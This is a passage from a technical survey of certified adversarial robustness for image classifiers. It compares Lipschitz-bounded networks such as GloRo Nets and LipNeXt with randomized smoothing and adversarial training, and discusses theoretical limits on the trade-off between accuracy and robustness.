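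On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by just 0.4 points, but the conventional network was weak to begin with, which left little room for a visible loss. That network reached 35.9%, while LipNeXt has since reached 45.5% on the same benchmark under a strict Lipschitz bound. The GloRo Net also certified only 63% of the images it classified correctly, compared with 76% on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that the Lipschitz bound was looser on Tiny-ImageNet, where the steepest slope the search found was 47% of the bound, compared with 70% on CIFAR-10 and 83% on MNIST.

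Even when their layouts matched, the two kinds of network differed in other ways. On CIFAR-10, the GloRo Net used MinMax activations and trained for 800 epochs, while the conventional network used ReLU and stopped after 115.

Earlier certified methods lost much more clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, BCP reached 65.7% clean accuracy and 51.3% certified accuracy. KW, a 2018 method that bounds the network's outputs by solving a relaxed optimisation problem, reached 60.1% and 50.9%. The GloRo Net cut the loss in clean accuracy from 20 points or more to 8.7. Its certified accuracy of 58.4% was slightly below the 58.7% for BCOP and 59.1% for the Cayley layer that Leino and colleagues list in an appendix. They call these ballpark figures because the papers used different architectures and data preparation.

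### Training and certification time

Leino and colleagues also timed each method on CIFAR-10. The total training times below are their seconds per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total training | Certifying the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1.8 | 115 | 3.5 minutes | not possible |
| GloRo | 6.9 | 800 | 1.5 hours | 0.4 seconds |
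| BCP | 47.5 | 200 | 2.6 hours | 5.8 seconds |
| KW | 516.8 | 60 | 8.6 hours | 42 minutes |
| Randomized smoothing | about as conventional | – | – | 10.2 hours |

Leino and colleagues describe the resources needed to train a GloRo Net as closer to those for conventional training than to those for BCP or KW. This is true of time per epoch and memory use, but the GloRo Net needed seven times as many epochs as the conventional network, so its total training time was about 27 times as long. The KW timings come from a different graphics card, but the hardware is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

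### Scores in 2026

Hu and colleagues published LipNeXt in January 2026, and its scores still appear to be the best deterministic results at the end of 2026. The table covers networks trained without extra data. Adding generated images to the training set raises the CIFAR scores further.

| Benchmark and radius | LipNeXt, clean | LipNeXt, certified | Best earlier certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 70.6% |
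| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 40.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

The earlier results belong to BRONet, except the one at radius 1, which belongs to LiResNet.

In five years, certified accuracy rose by 14.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's clean accuracy almost equals that of the conventional network in the 2021 experiment, and the gap between clean and certified accuracy narrowed from 18.6 points to 11.8. We can't split LipNeXt's gap as we did the GloRo Net's, because Hu and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack.

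LipNeXt certifies 86% of its correct answers on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-100, although the image size and radius are the same. Margins are probably thinner on CIFAR-100 because, with 100 classes instead of ten, another class is more likely to score close to the correct one.

Part of LipNeXt's lead comes from its size, since the scores above are for networks with 256 million parameters on the smaller benchmarks and two billion on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues write that even their 64-million-parameter network beats earlier work by clear margins. This is true on Tiny-ImageNet, where it certifies 32.0% and BRONet 29.0%. On CIFAR-10, it leads by 60 test images (71.2% against 70.6%), and BRONet's clean accuracy is 0.1 points higher.

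### Larger radii

Certified accuracy falls quickly at radii beyond the usual 36/255. This table gives the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues collected at 72/255 and 108/255.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
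| CPL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |

At 108/255, the ranking nearly reverses. Prach and Lampert's 2022 AOL network has the lowest clean accuracy in the table and the highest certified accuracy at this radius. Its clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower than the larger LipNeXt's, and its certified accuracy is 5.7 points higher. The smaller LipNeXt also overtakes the larger one at 72/255 and 108/255.

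Comparing two networks at one radius can miss most of the difference between them. CPL and AOL certify almost the same share of images at 36/255, but at 108/255 they are 16 points apart. The layer is probably not the main cause, because the training loss can also trade clean accuracy for wider margins. The trade-off also doesn't seem to be fixed. On CIFAR-100, the larger LipNeXt certifies 22.2% at 108/255, slightly more than AOL's 20.7%, and its clean accuracy is 13.7 points higher.

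On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues report that BRONet has a clean accuracy of 49.3% and certified accuracies of 37.6%, 27.9% and 19.6% at the three radii, in order of increasing radius. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1 is stronger than it first appears, since that radius is more than twice 108/255. But Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for the larger radius, which lowered clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%.

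Radius 1 may also be the fairer choice for ImageNet. An ImageNet picture cropped to 224×224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. On a 0–255 scale, a perturbation of 36/255 spread evenly shifts each value by 0.09 on ImageNet and 0.65 on CIFAR-10, while a radius of 1 shifts each ImageNet value by 0.66. By this measure, the 73.2% on CIFAR-10 should be compared with 22.4% on ImageNet rather than 41.2%.

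### Against conventional networks

The 2021 experiment used a small conventional network as its baseline, which made the GloRo Net's loss of accuracy look small. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers do considerably better than that baseline. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 93.2% over 25 runs of AirBench94, a setup designed for fast training rather than the highest score. The unconstrained ReLU network that Anil and colleagues trained in 2019 reached 95.3%. Compared with that network, the 2021 GloRo Net would lose 18.3 points of clean accuracy instead of 8.7.

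The accuracy gap is larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. In *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), the best conventionally trained network scored 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 75.6% on CIFAR-100. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 8.0 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 18.2 points lower on CIFAR-100. Its certified accuracy is 19.8 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 31.5 points lower on CIFAR-100.

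The networks also differ in architecture, size and training, so these differences do not isolate how much the Lipschitz bound reduces accuracy. If anything, they understate the reduction, because the conventional networks are much smaller than LipNeXt and were not designed for record scores. A proper test would remove the constraint from LipNeXt, tune the unconstrained version as carefully as the original and compare the two. Hu and colleagues do not report such a test, so the 2021 experiment still compares the most closely matched architectures, although its baseline is weak.

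### Against adversarial training

Like certified networks, adversarially trained networks lose clean accuracy. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) quotes a CIFAR-10 result for TRADES, the form of adversarial training that inspired one of the GloRo losses. TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under PGD. Its clean accuracy is almost the same as LipNeXt's and about ten points below that of a good conventional network.

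The robust accuracy figures are much harder to compare, because they measure two kinds of robustness and neither implies the other. Zhang and colleagues let the TRADES attack change every colour value by up to 0.031, or about eight levels. Changing all 3,072 values by this amount gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.72, twelve times the usual certified radius of 36/255. But that radius allows a single value to change by 36 levels, which the TRADES limit rules out.

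Brau and colleagues report a best accuracy under attack of 74% on CIFAR-10. Its closeness to LipNeXt's certified 73.2% is a coincidence. The 74% is an upper limit from known attacks of the TRADES type, which alter every value a little, whereas the 73.2% is a proved lower limit for a much shorter ℓ2 distance. The adversarially trained network also learned from 300 million generated images, 6,000 for each real training image, while LipNeXt used none for this score.

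LipNeXt loses roughly as much clean accuracy in certifying robustness to small perturbations as TRADES loses in training for uncertified robustness to larger ones. There is no practical way to check which of an adversarially trained network's answers are robust, so the network cannot abstain on those that aren't. It may resist attacks well, but it is not globally robust as Leino and colleagues defined the term.

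### Against randomized smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading ways to certify ℓ2 robustness. Smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. Suppose a copy gets the winning label with probability p, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If a single rival receives all the other votes, which is the worst case, then

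certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25, a label needs about 71% of the votes to certify a radius of 36/255, and 90% of the votes certifies 0.32.

Brau and colleagues point out that the radius certified by randomized smoothing is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. After the transformation Φ⁻¹, the vote shares have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any underlying classifier. Smoothing can therefore use any strong conventional network that stays accurate on noisy inputs, without special layers or activations.

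However, the program cannot compute p exactly, so it estimates p by counting votes. Its estimate is conservative, with at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true p. If all n copies receive the same label, the estimate is 0.001 to the power 1/n. With 100 copies it is 0.933, which certifies a radius of 0.375 at σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies it is 0.99993, which certifies a radius of 0.95. Large radii therefore need many copies, which is why smoothing took ten hours on the CIFAR-10 test set. It was about 90,000 times slower than the GloRo Net, roughly in line with the 100,000 copies it may need per image.

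Leino and colleagues write that smoothing typically certifies more images than GloRo Nets, but in their own results each method wins twice.

| Benchmark and radius | GloRo, clean | GloRo, certified | Smoothing, clean | Smoothing, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 98.8% | 97.4% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 99.0% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 74.1% | 64.2% |
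| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 23.4% | 16.9% |

LipNeXt's 73.2% is now well above the 64.2% that smoothing reached on CIFAR-10 in this comparison, but smoothing has also improved, and its advantage is clearest at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues list 49% for the original smoothing method and 59% for MACER, a 2020 version that trains the network to enlarge its certified radius and had a clean accuracy of 81%. AOL, the best Lipschitz network in the radius table, certifies 49.0% at the smaller radius of 108/255 (0.42) and has a clean accuracy of only 71.6%.

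The difference on ImageNet is larger still. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise before classification and certified 71% at radius 0.5. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at radius 0.14 and 22.4% at radius 1. The training data differed, because Carlini and colleagues used an existing diffusion model and classifier, while Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt from scratch only on ImageNet. Even so, it is hard to attribute a gap this large to data alone.

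Some newer smoothing scores look better than comparable ℓ2 scores would because they use a different distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 75.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, where ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values in an image. That guarantee covers every ℓ2 perturbation only up to 3/√3072, or 0.054, which is less than half the ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

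Hu and colleagues also note that smoothing takes so much computation that most evaluations of it have used 1,000 images or fewer. With 1,000 images, a score near 60% is uncertain by about three points either way, compared with one point for the full CIFAR-10 test set. Small differences between smoothing and Lipschitz networks are therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

Unlike a Lipschitz certificate, a smoothing certificate can be wrong because of unlucky sampling. With an error rate of at most 0.1%, we would expect up to ten wrong certificates in 10,000 images. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable for security-critical uses and add that a lower error rate would need many more noisy copies of each image. The second objection seems overstated, because if all 100,000 copies agree, lowering the error rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% shortens the certified radius by only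 about 5%, and doubling the number of copies restores it.

An attacker who can repeat a query is a more serious problem. If the program draws new noise each time, every attempt gives an image that should not receive a certificate another chance to get one. At an error rate of 0.1%, the probability that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds could be as high as 63%. A Lipschitz network returns the same answer every time, so repeating a query doesn't help the attacker.

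## Is the accuracy cost unavoidable?

The accuracy gap between certified and conventional networks could be a limit of the classification problem or a shortcoming of current methods. If images of cats and ships lay very close together, no classifier could be both accurate and robust on them. Measurements on standard benchmarks suggest that images from different classes lie much farther apart than the usual certification radii require. Several theorems show that a function with a small Lipschitz constant could then correctly classify and certify nearly all of them. These theorems show only that such a function exists, however. A network still has to learn it from a limited number of images, and the computed Lipschitz bound has to be tight enough to be useful.

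### Two problems where robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification problem in which every highly accurate classifier is vulnerable to small changes in its input. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, for example 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

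A single weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but averaging all d weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has standard deviation 1/√d, so with η = 3/√d its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. For 10,000 weak features, this η is 0.03.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06 in this example. Shifting all the weak features by this amount changes their mean from ηy to −ηy, so the averaging classifier is almost always wrong. The first feature changes too little to flip its sign, so a classifier that looks only at that sign has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

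No other classifier can avoid the conflict. Take an attacked input whose label is 1 and whose first feature is correct. It looks exactly like an unaltered input whose label is −1 and whose first feature is wrong. Any classifier must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. The first kind is 19 times as common as the second, so each point of clean accuracy above 95% costs 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

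δ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19%. More training data would not raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

The argument relies on the only robust feature being noisy and on the attacker being able to change every feature at once. The second assumption matters for ℓ2 certification because changing 10,000 features by 0.06 each requires an ℓ2 distance of 6, while flipping the first feature requires only 2. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the averaging classifier is still correct and robust on 99.8% of inputs, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness almost disappears.

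Zhang and colleagues constructed a simpler example of the conflict, with no noise. Their inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows the labels makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but every input is within ε of a switch, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε always succeeds. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The example depends on the classes alternating at the same scale as the attack. If the attacker could move inputs only a tenth as far, about 80% of them would be too far from a switch for the attack to succeed.

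### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images are this close together. A classifier can be correct and robust at radius ε on two images from different classes only if they are more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would need both labels. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any single value.

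| Dataset | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Usual ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (9 classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the radius. Yang and colleagues excluded a few images from the last two datasets to get these figures. Three pictures in Restricted ImageNet, for example, appear twice, once labeled "cat" and once labeled "dog", so no classifier can get both copies right.

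The table does not settle the question for ℓ2 certificates. An ℓ2 distance is never smaller than the ℓ∞ distance, so CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart, but a radius of 36/255 requires more than twice that radius, or 0.282. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) reports ℓ2 distances measured directly. 95% of images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class on CIFAR-10, and at least 4.06 on MNIST. Some classifier could therefore be right and robust on 95% of the images at radii up to 2.29 on CIFAR-10, which is 16 times the usual radius, and up to 2.03 on MNIST, which is about 1.3 times the larger MNIST radius of 1.58. Overlap between classes cannot explain why LipNeXt certifies only 73.2% on CIFAR-10.

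Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They note that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution aren't separated, because normally distributed features can take any value. But a finite sample from that distribution would easily pass their separation test. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, while the attack changes each feature by only 0.06. Even in a sample of 50,000, the closest such pair would be about 4 apart. Separation in a sample therefore shows that some classifier is accurate and robust on those images, but not that one could do as well on new images.

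Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured images rather than the distribution the images came from. They argue that very close pairs must be rare, since the test sets contain none, but a test set from the constructed distribution wouldn't contain any either. Human vision is probably better evidence, because people have no trouble with such small changes to an image. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier might match human accuracy and still be less accurate than a conventional network.

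### A global bound can certify as much as local bounds

Even if the classes are far enough apart, a GloRo Net is also limited by using one Lipschitz bound for the whole input space. For example, suppose a function on the number line rises from −1 to 1 between −0.1 and 0.1 and is flat elsewhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, so its global certificate at the input 1 is only 0.1, although the decision boundary is 1 away. A local bound gives a larger certificate because the function is flat near that input. But g(x) = x gives the same labels with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so its global certificate at the input 1 is the full distance to the boundary.

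Leino and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that such a replacement always exists for a finite set of inputs. The theorem covers a classifier that predicts one of two classes from the sign of a single output f(x), and a finite set S of inputs that local Lipschitz constants certify at radius ε. Some function g agrees with f on the label of every input in S, and g's global Lipschitz constant certifies all of them at ε. If f gives all the inputs in S one label, g can be a constant function. Otherwise, the proof has four steps.

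1. **Separate the labels.** Two inputs in S with different labels are more than 2ε apart, by the same midpoint argument as above. This is Lemma 1 in the paper.
2. **Build the function.** Give every point in the input space the label of its nearest neighbour in S, and let B be the boundary between the two labels. Define g(x) as the distance from x to B, with a plus sign on the positive side and a minus sign on the negative side.
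3. **Bound its slope.** If two points are on the same side of B, their distances to B differ by at most the distance between them. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses B, so their distances to B add up to at most the length of that line. In both cases g changes by no more than its input does, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.
4. **Check the margins.** Any point b on B has two nearest neighbours in S with different labels, both equally far from b. These neighbours are more than 2ε apart, so each is more than ε from b. Every other input in S is at least as far away. Every input in S is therefore more than ε from B, so |g| exceeds ε there and the global certificate reaches ε.

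The last step of the published proof gives the separation as ε, which would guarantee a distance of only ε/2 from the boundary. Lemma 1 supplies the missing factor of 2, so the theorem holds. Leino and colleagues extend it to several classes by giving each class its own output, which equals the distance to B inside that class's region and zero elsewhere.

Similar constructions already existed. In 2018, Huster and colleagues used cones centred on the data points to build a function with a small global Lipschitz constant. Yang and colleagues used the distance from an input to each class, divided by the radius r. They describe their function as locally Lipschitz, but the distance to a fixed set never changes faster than the input does, so the same constant holds everywhere.

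All three constructions require the labels in advance. If S contains the test images, g certifies them too, but only someone who already has their labels could build it. If S contains only training images, g gives each new image the label of its nearest training image. Huster and colleagues warn that a function like theirs is likely to generalise poorly.

### A small slope does not limit the shape of the boundary

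Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that 1-Lipschitz networks can draw decision boundaries as complicated as those of conventional networks, so limited boundaries do not explain the lost accuracy. Dividing all of any conventional network's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz and leaves every prediction unchanged, so its clean accuracy stays the same.

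But this rescaling does not make the network more robust, because it shrinks the margins by the same factor. Dividing the logits of Leino and colleagues' conventional CIFAR-10 network by its Lipschitz bound of 12 million would make it 1-Lipschitz but still certify no images.

Béthune and colleagues also prove a stronger result for two-class problems where the set of inputs is bounded and each class is a closed set. Some 1-Lipschitz function then labels every input correctly and has slope 1 almost everywhere. One such function is the signed distance to the decision boundary, as in Theorem 3. Its certificate at each input equals the true distance to the boundary, so no other function with the same boundary can certify more. These conditions imply a gap between the classes, but the gap can be arbitrarily small, and a small gap limits the certificates near it.

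Their experiments show that trained networks have some of this flexibility. One 1-Lipschitz network learned the signed distance to a snowflake-shaped curve with sharp corners. Another reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels, which it could do only by memorising them. But a network can memorise labels without large margins, so we can infer little about certified accuracy from this result. Béthune and colleagues blame much of the low accuracy in earlier work on poorly chosen loss parameters, especially the temperature.

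### Fitting the training images and generalising

For adversarially trained networks, most of the shortfall in robustness occurs only on images outside the training set. Yang and colleagues compared training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. The training figures below are their test figures plus the train-test gaps they report.

| Training method | Clean, training | Clean, test | Under PGD, training | Under PGD, test |
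|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES with dropout | 96.6% | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% |

An adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 93.5% of training images but only 43.5% of test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test robustness for TRADES by 16 points. About 12 of those points came from lower training accuracy and only 4 from higher test accuracy.

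Yang and colleagues also trained networks on the test images themselves, which gave 99.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. A standard architecture can therefore represent a function that is accurate and withstands PGD on those images, but ordinary training has to find such a function without using them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which mainly uses 1-Lipschitz classifiers, also identifies generalisation as the difficulty and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

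There is a theoretical guarantee of generalisation for 1-Lipschitz functions, but it is far too weak to help. Béthune and colleagues consider two-class models that abstain whenever the output is smaller than a margin m. They bound the VC dimension of these models, which is the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension means that enough examples will guarantee good performance on new inputs. For inputs of dimension n, they prove that it lies between

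(1/m)ⁿ · V and (3/m)ⁿ · V,

where V is the volume of the input space divided by the volume of a ball of radius 1. The bound does not depend on the size of the network, so a larger network does not weaken the guarantee. But for images the size of CIFAR-10's and a margin of 36/255, even the lower limit exceeds 10⁶⁰⁰⁰, and the training set has 50,000 images. Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of the input space, so learning them should take far fewer examples, but the theorem does not show how many.

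Huster and colleagues found that the certificates of early Lipschitz networks were about as weak on training images as on new ones, and that larger networks and longer training did little to improve them. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST with a penalty on its Lipschitz bound. Increasing the penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, but further increases lowered accuracy without improving robustness. This suggests that the networks could not represent the required function under the bound used.

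### Bends and corners

Huster and colleagues trace part of this problem to ReLU. They follow a function along a straight line through the input space, add up every change in its slope, and add its steepness at the two far ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and the steepness is 1 at each end, so the total is 4. They prove that a ReLU network with a layer-by-layer ℓ∞ bound of k has a total of at most 2k.

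Every extra bend therefore makes the bound looser. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine bends has a total of 20, so a ReLU network that computes it must have a bound of at least 10, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Its certificates are at most a tenth as large as the true constant would give. Huster and colleagues write that the result also limits ℓ2 bounds because a matrix's spectral norm is never larger than its largest row sum of absolute values, but the column (1, 1)ᵀ is a counterexample, with a largest row sum of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. The theorem of Anil and colleagues on ReLU and gradient length is firmer evidence for the ℓ2 case.

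MinMax networks avoid the problem with |x|, but they share another limitation with ReLU networks. Both are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and compute a linear function on each. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023), Klas Leino points out that the edge of the certified region must therefore consist of flat pieces. But the points at distance exactly ε from a decision boundary form a rounded surface around its corners, so a Lipschitz certificate for a piecewise-linear network cannot match that surface exactly.

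Suppose one class fills the quarter of the plane where x and y are both negative, and the other class fills the rest. The function max(x, y) separates them and is 1-Lipschitz. At the point (1, 1) it certifies a radius of 1, but the nearest point of the other class is the corner at (0, 0), which is √2 away, so the certificate covers only 71% of the true distance. Adding a third linear piece gives max(x, y, (x + y)/√2), which makes the certificate exact at (1, 1) and raises the worst case to 92%.

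This correction takes few pieces in two dimensions, but in higher dimensions the loss is larger and correcting it takes many more. For a similar corner where 100 flat faces meet, the largest coordinate certifies only a tenth of the true distance in the worst direction. The universal approximation theorem for MinMax networks implies that a large enough network can get arbitrarily close to the signed distance, at least under the weight constraints the theorem assumes. Piecewise linearity therefore mainly limits what a network of practical size can certify.

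### How tight the bounds are after training

Theorem 3 concerns the true Lipschitz constant, but a GloRo Net certifies with a computed bound that may be much larger. Leino and colleagues measured the bound and the steepest slopes they could find by search. The MNIST figures are for the networks at radius 1.58.

| Benchmark | Conventional network, bound | GloRo, bound | GloRo, steepest slope found | Slope as share of bound | GloRo, average local slope |
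|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,000 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 83% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 million | 15.8 | 11.0 | 70% | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 22 million | 12.5 | 5.9 | 47% | 0.8 |

GloRo training makes the Lipschitz bound smaller and tighter. On MNIST, the conventional network's bound was nearly 400 times the steepest slope found, and on Tiny-ImageNet it was about 60,000 times. For the GloRo Nets, the bound was at most about twice the steepest slope found.

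Leino and colleagues estimate that the remaining looseness lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most about six points. The reduction may be smaller, because the search started from only 100 random pairs of test images and may have missed steeper slopes. Searching also becomes harder as images get larger, so part of the apparent looseness on Tiny-ImageNet may come from the search. Leino and colleagues also suggest that they used fewer rounds of power iteration on the larger benchmarks, but they list five rounds for every MinMax network in their settings.

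*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) introduces LipLT, a global bound that is provably tighter than the product of the layers' norms and does not require changing the network. Orthogonal layers go further and remove most of the looseness by design. LipNeXt uses such layers, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still 11.8 points below its clean accuracy, so loose products of norms cannot be the main cause of the remaining gap.

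The last column of the table shows a larger departure from Theorem 3. The function in the proof is equally steep everywhere, so a global bound is sufficient and a local bound would not improve on it. Training did not produce a function of this kind. In the trained networks, the average slope near a test image was only 35% of the global bound on MNIST, 23% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on Tiny-ImageNet.

### What local bounds gain

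*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested how much accuracy a local bound could recover. For each image, the method computes a range for every unit's pre-activation value over all inputs within ε of the image. If a ReLU unit's range is entirely negative, its output is zero for all of those inputs and cannot contribute to any change, so the method deletes the unit's row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. It then computes the spectral norms of the smaller matrices.

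For example, the matrix diag(3, 1) has spectral norm 3. If the first unit is off throughout the ball, only the second row remains and the norm falls to 1. Deleting rows and columns never increases a spectral norm, so the local bound is never worse than the global one. Huang and colleagues also capped the activations at learned thresholds, which makes more units constant near each image. This let them remove more than 45% of the rows and columns.

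The model is still globally robust with local bounds, because the midpoint argument requires only local robustness at each labelled input. The table compares networks trained with global and local bounds, at radius 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on the other benchmarks. BCP is the earlier deterministic method that the GloRo Net competed with.

| Benchmark | Activation | Loss | Clean, global | Clean, local | Certified, global | Certified, local |
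|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | GloRo | 92.9% | 96.3% | 50.1% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | GloRo | 70.7% | 76.4% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | BCP | 65.7% | 70.7% | 51.3% | 54.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ReLU | GloRo | 31.3% | 37.4% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MinMax | GloRo, then BCP | 77.0% | 77.4% | 58.4% | 60.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MinMax | GloRo, then BCP | 35.5% | 36.9% | 22.4% | 23.4% |

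With ReLU, local bounds raised clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points and certified accuracy by up to 6. With MinMax, certified accuracy rose by only 1 to 2 points, and some of that gain may come from the loss function, since the global networks used the GloRo loss and the local ones used the BCP loss.

The local bound makes little difference unless it is used during training. When Huang and colleagues applied it to a BCP network that had already been trained, certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%. Training with the local bound raised certified accuracy to 54.3% and clean accuracy by five points. The global bound alone could still certify 51.0% on the new network, almost as much as on the original.

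Local bounds also take more computation per image. Power iteration needed an average of 137 rounds to converge for one layer of the CIFAR-10 network. An evaluation needs local bounds only for images that the global bound cannot certify and PGD cannot break, which made up 13.8% of the test set. A deployed network would need the extra computation for every input that the global bound cannot certify, unless an attack has already shown that the prediction is not robust.

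Newer methods compute tighter local bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) describes one whose computation grows only linearly with the network's depth. In small enough regions, its bounds come close to the network's actual slope. But the method assumes an activation that acts on each value separately, so it does not apply directly to MinMax. It is also used to analyse networks that are already trained, and Huang and colleagues gained only half a point from that kind of analysis.

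Better layers and larger networks have since raised certified accuracy much more than local bounds did. LipNeXt, which uses only a global bound, reaches 73.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 12.5 points more than Huang and colleagues' best network.

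## How does the loss function set the balance between accuracy and robustness?

A Lipschitz bound makes a network's certificates correct, but their size depends on the loss function used in training. Most losses in this field have one setting for the target margin and another for the weight given to images the network already classifies correctly. Prach and Lampert moved the clean accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 79.8% to 48.2% by changing only these two settings.

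### Why a bound alone certifies little

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network labels every image correctly, but always with a margin of 0.01. Its certificates are valid, but each covers a radius of only 0.007, a twentieth of the usual 36/255, so its certified accuracy at 36/255 is zero. Brau and colleagues call a model with such small margins certifiable but not robust. Béthune and colleagues point out that scaling down any network's logits is enough to satisfy the Lipschitz constraint, so the constraint doesn't prevent small margins, and training has to reward wide ones explicitly.

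Wide margins can conflict with accuracy. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz function g is positive for cats and negative for ships, so the certified radius at each image is |g|. Suppose also that a picture of a ship lies 0.3 away from a picture of a cat. If training raises g to 0.5 at the cat, g is at least 0.2 at the ship, and the network labels the ship "cat". The network can classify both correctly only if their certified radii add up to at most 0.3. When many cats surround one ship, a loss that rewards a radius of 0.5 may be lowest when the network misclassifies the ship.

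Few real images are this close together, so the data do not force this conflict at a radius of 36/255. But a network relies on general cues to label new images, and some useful ones change an image only slightly. A cue that changes the image by 0.1 can shift the difference between two logits by at most 0.14, while certifying images on both sides of the boundary at 36/255 takes a shift of 0.4. Training for wide margins therefore probably makes the network rely less on fine detail that would help its clean accuracy.

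### Offset and temperature

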